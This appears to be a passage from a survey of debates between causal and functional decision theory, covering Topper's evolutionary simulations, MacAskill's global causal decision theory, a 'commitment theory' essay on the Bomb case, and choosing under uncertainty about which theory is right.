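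Schwarz prefers to judge theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agents came to face them. CDT usually does better by that test, because the CDT agent gets more once the boxes are full or the blackmailer has made his threat. He admits that he can't prove this is the better test.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested testing decision theories the way programmers test software. Each thought experiment would be a program that takes a strategy and returns a score, and a theory would pass only if its strategy scored highest. Schwarz replied that someone still has to decide what counts as passing. In Bomb, going left scores higher if the program runs the predictor on each strategy, but going right scores higher if the program starts with the bomb already in the left box.

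### An evolutionary model

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tries to settle the question by simulating populations in which agents reproduce according to their payoffs. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce and 1% die, with the odds favouring those who have earned more, and 0.1% switch to a random type. Topper assumes that agents reveal something about themselves, so that others can predict them better than chance. He leaves out EDT because of its problems and its unpopularity.

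In Topper's model of the transparent boxes, one box holds 1,000 and the other holds 10,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expects the agent to take only that one. FDT agents average 9,910 a round and CDT agents 1,100. FDT spreads so fast that the population ends up much the same after 200 generations even if every agent starts with CDT. Topper then picks random payoffs and a random predictor accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly takes over in three of six runs. When the accuracy is too low to make one-boxing the better policy, FDT agents take both boxes and do no better than CDT agents.

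He also models a one-off prisoner's dilemma with three types of agent: FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect, who represent CDT. Each player scores 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 10 and the other player 1. Each player receives a signal that identifies the other's type with 90% accuracy, and FDT agents cooperate only when it identifies the other player as an FDT agent. With equal numbers of each type, the first generation averages 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for defectors and 3.1 for cooperators. FDT agents then spread. If the signal is at most 60% accurate, FDT agents always defect and do no better than the defectors.

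The prisoner's dilemma is a doubtful test by Greene's standard. The signal indicates what type of agent a player is rather than what she will do, so FDT agents reward others for appearing to use FDT, and defect against anyone they recognise as an unconditional cooperator. The transparent boxes are a better test, because the predictor there responds only to the choice it forecasts.

In a third game, everyone tries to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Topper has his CDT agents leave other CDT agents out of their estimate of the average, which puts them at a disadvantage from the start. The population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. He acknowledges that this model of CDT is rather shallow, and nothing in CDT prevents an agent from forming accurate beliefs about what similar agents will guess.

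The transparent-box simulation shows that a disposition to take one box spreads when predictors can detect it and offspring inherit it, which causalists already accept. Topper uses average payoffs over many rounds to decide who reproduces, and so assumes that we should judge dispositions rather than acts. Whenever an FDT agent sees two full boxes, she still leaves 1,000 behind.

Selection also acts on what agents do, whatever theory they follow. Schwarz points out that evolution could change what people want so that they resist blackmail or cooperate with each other. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and one who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own stays silent. Schwarz would build that kind of agent for a world like ours. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations almost never arise.

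### Advice about commitments

MacAskill also thinks the two sides are answering different questions. In chess, checkmate decides who has won, but players do better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a theory can define which acts are right without being a good procedure to follow. He reads Yudkowsky and Soares as mostly asking which procedure is best to run. He doubts the answer is FDT, since no human brain could do its calculations at every moment.

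His own proposal, global causal decision theory, is to judge acts, people, rules and anything else separately by their causal effects. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, while the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. Demski replies that we can also judge what an agent's algorithm outputs when its input is the scene in Bomb. "Left" is the better output, because the predictor runs the same algorithm. Under global causal decision theory, then, "left" can be the right output even though taking Left is the wrong act.

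*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* uses this separation to recommend making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed yourself to. Decision theory is then about which choices are rational, while commitment theory is about how to make your future self choose irrationally when that is beneficial. In the essay's version of Bomb, the agent has made this commitment. Terrified, she reaches for the safe box, but finds that she can't betray her earlier self, and burns. The essay claims that commitment theory recommends the same acts as FDT without claiming that they are rational or that anyone can change the past. It adds that whether a person could keep such a commitment is an empirical question.

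The essay calls the general commitment tautologically good. A causalist would consider it pointless against a predictor who gathered its evidence before the commitment was made, and harmful in cases like Newcomb's Revenge. The essay answers the first objection by saying that nobody has yet predicted any of us in enough detail for it to matter. That may be true of people, but the answer sets aside the cases in which FDT and a causal theory of commitment disagree.

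It also matters whether the commitment is binding. If the agent can't take the safe box, a causalist can say that she has no choice to make, and that she was right to bind herself even though it turned out badly. If she can take it, she still has to decide whether loyalty to her earlier self is worth dying for. She might value that loyalty more than her life, but then CDT also tells her to take the left box, because her preferences have changed.

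Dai replied that the essay gives up too much. He regards "rational" as part of what we mean by what one should do, and he doesn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational while there may still be a simpler account on which we should always do what is rational. He considers this more important than making the recommendations easier to accept. The author replied that rationality might have two facets, one for decisions and one for commitments. Dai worried that this compromise would win more converts in the short run but cause more confusion later. In the end, the author doesn't believe in the new framing either, and thinks a full defence of going left has to deal with metaphysical questions, such as whether other possible versions of you are real.

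### What depends on the word "rational"

Some of this dispute is about words. MacAskill and the defenders of FDT can agree that, before the forecast, it is better to be someone who would go left, and that an agent who sees the bomb and knows she is real will live if she goes right. If they disagree only about whether "rational" describes the disposition or the act, they can use a separate word for each. An engineer who wants to build an agent for a known set of predictors doesn't need to settle this, because she can work out which policy does best with those predictors.

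Other parts of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used words the same way. An agent who sees the bomb and has made no commitment has to take one of the boxes, and FDT and CDT give her opposite advice. They also disagree about whether a system should modify itself when a blackmailer has already studied its original code. Whether the agent facing the bomb might be the simulation is a question about her evidence, and the answer can change what CDT tells her to do.

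Someone who is unsure which theory is right still has to choose. A commenter on the essay about commitments argued that nobody can be confident enough in a decision theory to go left in Bomb. Going right gives up about $100 if FDT is right, while going left costs $999,900 if CDT is right. Assuming these amounts are comparable across theories, someone who weighs them by how likely she thinks each theory is will go right if she gives CDT a probability of more than about 0.01%. A good predictor would foresee that, so she would almost always find a bomb in Left and pay the $100.
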